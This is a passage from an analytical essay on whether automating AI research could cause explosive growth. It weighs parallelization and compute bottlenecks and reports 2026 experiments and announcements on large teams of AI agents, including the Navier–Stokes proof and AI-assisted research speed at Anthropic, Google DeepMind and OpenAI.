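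A ceiling need not prevent an explosion if it rises quickly enough. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that in the whole economy, bottlenecks do not stop explosive growth if the automation of tasks advances fast enough.

### How many copies can work at once

All these models keep λ constant however large the population becomes, so a large enough population could finish any project in any length of time, however short. Trammell (2026) rejects this in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, a July report for the research group Epoch AI. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds.

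Phil Trammell proposes that the effective amount of research is limited by whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the "parallelization technology" that lets them work at the same time. This technology includes anything that helps divide, coordinate and recombine work, such as a simulator that lets engineers test many factory layouts at once, or software for managing teams of AI agents. At any moment it limits how many researchers can be useful, and raising that limit is itself a research problem.

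What follows depends on how quickly the limit rises:

- If it rises at least as fast as the population of AI researchers, it never holds them back, and the usual forecasts stand.
- If it rises more slowly than the population but faster than the general level of technology, an explosion still happens, but more slowly.
- If it rises only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

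Trammell does not estimate which is most likely. He thinks a shortage of researchers has usually held technology back more than a shortage of ways to coordinate them. If so, history provides little evidence about the limit.

Trammell thinks that replacing people with copies could produce a big one-time jump in how many researchers can work together, because copies start fully trained and can share code and experiment logs. He thinks there would still be a limit, however. Copies would also share blind spots, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects that developers will eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones, because artificial networks are much easier to alter than brains.

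His argument only partly weakens Davidson's defence of the conversion. A limit on literal copies does not restrict what a smarter model can do alone, so the limit matters most if an explosion consists mainly of more copies. Some of the delay would affect any kind of mind, though, because some computations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones.

### Too few experiments

Experiments may hold copies back even if they coordinate perfectly. Greenblatt and Lifland (2025), in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, try to judge this by imagining three companies with the same total computing power, measured as chips multiplied by time:

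| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their ability | Median at a leading AI company | The usual mix | Level of the world's 100 best |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people. Most readers will expect SlowCorp to achieve far less than NormalCorp. Greenblatt and Lifland argue that these readers should also expect AutomatedCorp to achieve far more than NormalCorp, because the two differences are similar. They estimate a gain of at least about 10 times, with a best guess of 20. Anyone who thinks computing power would hold AutomatedCorp back has to explain why labour matters so much more below today's level than above it.

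They allowed for crowding by making the second increase in staff much larger. They assumed a λ of about 0.7 for the growth from 800 to 4,000 people and 0.3 for the growth from 4,000 to 200,000, so each increase is worth a factor of about three. One commenter still worried that a thousand research groups might produce the same 20 insights 50 times over. The reply was that most of the effect in the example comes from speed. Even at a λ of 0.4, fifty times as many workers are worth only about as much as a fivefold increase in speed, and AutomatedCorp's speed increases fiftyfold.

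A more damaging objection is that SlowCorp would have more than 600,000 chips per researcher and would not know how to use them, because today's methods suit today's ratio of people to chips. A company suddenly given that many chips would struggle, but one that had always had them would have automated much more of its work and might do far better. The commenter who raised this objection could not guess how much better, and concluded that the comparison gave no useful intuition. Greenblatt and Lifland had pointed out that the computing power used in AI research had grown more than ten-millionfold in about twelve years and kept helping, but that growth was gradual and gave researchers time to adapt.

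Other commenters argued that the scarce resource is experiments at close to the scale of the best current models, rather than computing power in general, because many ideas that work on small models fail on large ones. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tested both views on 27 annual observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They examined how each company's mix of staff and computing power changed as computing became cheaper relative to wages.

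Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power of 2.58. At that value, labour could largely replace computing power, and extra copies would remain useful even if the number of chips stayed the same. When they used the number of near-frontier experiments instead of computing power, the estimate was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. If it is zero, extra researchers would add nothing without extra experiments. An explosion would then require ideas to become easier to find as the field advances, which they consider fairly implausible.

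The data are not enough to show which of the two is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they acknowledge that the second estimate "could be badly wrong" as a result.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, suggests that more efficient algorithms could get around the shortage, because each experiment would need less compute and the same chips could run more of them. Whitfill and Wu point out that this does not help if companies use the same efficiency gains to make their best models effectively larger, because near-frontier experiments then grow along with those models.

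In the discussion of the slow corporations, one reply suggested that AI researchers could plan for a final training run using about a thousandth of the available computing power, so that they could run many experiments at close to full scale. The smaller run would give up the equivalent of a little over four years of progress in algorithms, which a sufficiently fast workforce might soon recover. Davidson agreed that this was plausible, but he doubted that small models could replace large ones in every kind of research. He asked whether anyone could have developed tool use or reasoning models by experimenting only on systems the size of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, which may have been too weak for such experiments to show anything.

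## What experiments with teams of AI agents show

Researchers can now test part of Yudkowsky's idea that copies of an AI would avoid the losses he saw in human groups. They run several copies of a language model as agents, programs that use tools and work through a task over many steps, and compare the team with a single agent. The test is incomplete because, although today's agents have the same skill, they usually exchange their thoughts as ordinary text, much as the World Team did.

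### Teams help when the work can be divided

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- In an independent team, the agents work alone and a program joins their answers together without comparing them.
- In a centralised team, one agent hands out the work and checks the results.
- In a decentralised team, the agents debate until they agree.
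- A hybrid team has a coordinator but also lets the other agents talk to one another.

Researchers tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. Each team of agents had about as many tokens in total (the pieces of words that a model reads and writes) as a single agent working alone. The results therefore show whether splitting a fixed amount of thinking among several copies helps.

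| Task | Single agent's success rate | Best team, relative change | Worst team, relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Software repairs | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

The financial questions were easy to divide, since one agent could read company filings while another followed the news and a third studied the firm's operations. Crafting an item in Minecraft took a single agent three steps, each depending on the one before. A team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check the inventory, neither of which was necessary, and spent much of its budget on messages. The two tasks illustrate Yudkowsky's distinction between parallel and serial work on a very small scale. Across all the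 tasks and team types, the average effect of using a team was close to zero.

Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents stopped helping once a single agent succeeded about 45 per cent of the time. If this holds generally, extra agents will help less on any given task as models improve, though better models can also attempt harder tasks, where their success rate starts low. The evidence for the threshold is mixed. Some teams did slightly better than a single agent on office tasks, even though the single agent's success rate was well above 45 per cent. The link between a single agent's success rate and the benefit of adding agents was also no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounted for similarities among results from the same benchmark.

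The number of discussion turns grew faster than team size, roughly with its 1.7th power, and beyond three or four agents each had too little of the budget left to reason well. In a separate test with up to nine agents, teams using Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven. Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, had up to 32 agents build web applications and found that each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight. This is weak evidence for an ideal team size, since an agent may use fewer tokens simply because it has less to do.

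### Identical copies repeat the same mistakes

Suppose 101 advisers are each right 60 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is right about 98 per cent of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the vote is no more accurate than a single adviser. Copies of an AI are closer to the second case. They share the same training and therefore the same misconceptions, and the randomness in how they generate text adds only limited variety. Yudkowsky does not discuss this handicap in his 2013 argument.

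Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measured how severe it is. Their title refers to Maximilien Ringelmann, whose name psychologists give to the tendency of people to contribute less each as a group grows. They use a standard formula from survey statistics to convert N agents into an effective number of independent ones:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

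Here ρ (rho) measures how closely the agents' answers agree, from 0 for independent agents to 1 for agents that always agree. If ρ is 0.5, thirty agents count as slightly fewer than two independent agents, and no team, however large, counts as more than two.

Agreement may also weaken as a team grows, so Bertalanič and Fortuna describe it with two numbers, c and an exponent b (which they write as β):

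ρ = c · N^(−b)

If b is 0, the effective number never exceeds 1/c. If b is between 0 and 1, it keeps growing, but only about as fast as N^b. If b is 1 or more, it grows in proportion to the team's size.

They tested teams of up to 30 agents on difficult multiple-choice questions, arithmetic word problems and graduate-level science questions. In the debates, each agent answered alone and then revised its answer twice after seeing the others'. The exponent b was close to 0, so each team had a fixed ceiling:

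| Highest effective number of agents in a debate | Multiple choice | Word problems | Graduate science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small Chinese model | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Copies of Qwen2.5-32B, a larger version | 1.04 | 1.3 | 1.03 |
| A mixture of three small models from different developers | 1.9 | 2.9 | 1.8 |

Debate reduced variety most on the word problems, because agents tended to adopt the most common answer. When agents revised their answers without seeing the others', b was about 0.25 and 30 agents counted as about six. On that curve, 10,000 agents would count as about 30, though this extrapolates far beyond the data. The exponent b resembles the crowding exponent λ, and 0.25 is well below the 0.6 that Davidson and Houlden assumed. But b describes the variety of answers to short questions, which may be a poor guide to the pace of research.

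Seeing other agents' answers added little accuracy either. On the word problems, accuracy rose by 18 percentage points when agents reconsidered their own answers and by 16 when they debated. The gain seems to come from more time to think rather than from more agents.

Agents that know the right answer will also agree, so agreement is not always a fault. Shared correct answers probably explain part of the larger model's low ceiling. But Bertalanič and Fortuna also measured whether agents tended to be right or wrong on the same questions, and again found fixed ceilings.

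Mixing models raises the limit on how well a team can perform, but it can also bring in weaker members. In a small test on web research, Kim and colleagues found that mixed teams with a coordinator scored 12.6 percentage points lower, on average, than teams made up entirely of the stronger model.

### More copies of a weaker model

Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) varied both team size and model size in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*. They used Meta's Llama-3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 7 and 72 billion. Between one and eight agents spoke in turn for three rounds, each reading the whole conversation, and the first agent then gave the team's answer. The questions covered analogies and six academic subjects, including abstract algebra, physics and philosophy.

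Adding agents only made teams of the small models worse. Teams of the large models often improved at first and then declined, a pattern called an inverted U. In one test, Qwen2.5-72B scored 61 per cent on abstract algebra with two agents, 73 per cent with four and 65 per cent with eight. Each subject had only 17 questions, which the teams answered three times, so the score rose by six correct answers out of 51 and then fell by four. The decline was larger on some reasoning tasks, where Llama-3.1-70B lost 27 percentage points between one agent and eight.

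The decline persisted when Li and colleagues added filler to keep every conversation the same length, so longer transcripts alone did not cause it. In one philosophy discussion, teams of four or five Llama agents filled the conversation with apologies and praise while some agents introduced wrong interpretations. Models trained on human writing have picked up some of the social habits that hold back human groups, although Yudkowsky hoped that copies would lack them.

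The compute a model uses per token is roughly proportional to its size, and Li and colleagues found that token use grew with the square of the number of agents. Eight copies of the 8-billion-parameter model would therefore use several times as much compute as one copy of the 70-billion-parameter model. In these experiments, the larger model still did better than the eight copies, which did worse than a single copy of the smaller model.

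A weaker model can outperform a stronger one under other conditions. In the 2025 paper *Scaling LLM test-time compute optimally can be more effective than scaling model parameters*, which Bertalanič and Fortuna cite, Snell and colleagues reported that a small model with extra attempts and revisions could beat one 14 times larger when both used the same amount of computation. This held for problems the small model already solved some of the time. Repeated attempts can make a model succeed more often on such problems, but they help much less when it almost never succeeds.

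### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The largest successes of 2026 involved far bigger teams. In September, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the agents proved that a smooth outside force can make a fluid's speed become infinite in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a group of about 10,000 agents that found the proof 88 hours after the effort began. According to Scientific American, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI took up the problem after learning of a method he and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic were using. OpenAI denies having seen their work.

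The Navier–Stokes run shows that large teams of AIs can succeed at research, and it suggests why results from the smaller experiments may understate what teams can do. In Kim's experiments, a whole team shared about 4,800 tokens per task. The Navier–Stokes run used about 130 billion, or roughly 13 million per agent, so each agent had plenty left after reading its messages. The agents sent one message for about every 48,000 tokens they wrote, which suggests they did most of their thinking alone.

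OpenAI also tried to keep the copies from all trying the same thing. It asked some groups to prove that the equations always behave well and others to prove that they don't, encouraged a variety of approaches, and later passed the best ideas between groups. A computer could check the finished proof, so the team did not have to rely on a vote.

We can't tell from any of this how much the last thousand agents added. Suppose, for simplicity, that the agents worked independently and each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding the proof. Then 9,000 would almost certainly have been enough. If each had only a one-in-100,000 chance, the full 10,000 had less than a 10 per cent chance, and the last thousand added almost as much to it as the first. A single success could have happened in either case.

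The closest thing to a smaller run is OpenAI's work on the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to show that these can break down even without an outside force. But that problem was easier, and OpenAI then gave the Euler solution to the agents working on Navier–Stokes. It also moved agents over from other problems and switched them to a further-trained version of the model, so the agents became both more numerous and better during the work. OpenAI used its older model, GPT-6 Astra, to put the finished proof into a form a computer could check, but doesn't describe trying to find the proof with it.

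Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that Buckmaster and Alpöge, two expert mathematicians, used several AI models and had a computer-checked proof for a version of the Euler problem by 22 August, before OpenAI began its effort. They therefore made major progress by directing existing models, without OpenAI's new one. This is only a partial comparison with OpenAI's effort, because the two chose the approach themselves and solved a different problem.

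Anthropic's biology project leaves similar gaps. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes a system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing. Bassi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* that about 950 agents searched a large DNA database for 21 hours. CNN reported in October that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a former doctoral researcher at the University of Copenhagen, considered the discovery essentially the same as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Anthropic says it did not train Claude on users' conversations.

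In *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, Constantin (2026) reports that one agent noticed the unusual DNA repeats by eye. A database search can be split among many agents, so half as many might have found the same thing in about twice the time. But a weaker model might not have recognised the repeats as interesting, and more agents would not help if none of them could.

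### Research speed inside AI companies

Company measurements do not separate the effect of running more copies from the effect of better models, because staff are using more AI and better AI at the same time. In its November 2026 *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought AI help with research probably explained most of the speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

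In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. About 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. This fits Tadepalli's argument that abundant AI labour adds little while people must still do part of the work. However, a shortage of computing power for experiments could also explain the result.

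OpenAI's figures come closest to measuring quality alone. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), it estimated that its agents completed 46 per cent of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23 per cent in March. Running more copies on more tasks would not by itself raise that percentage, so better models or tools probably did. Success rates ranged from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users. But a higher success rate may not speed up research by the same proportion, and OpenAI did not report how much progress more copies of the same model would have made.
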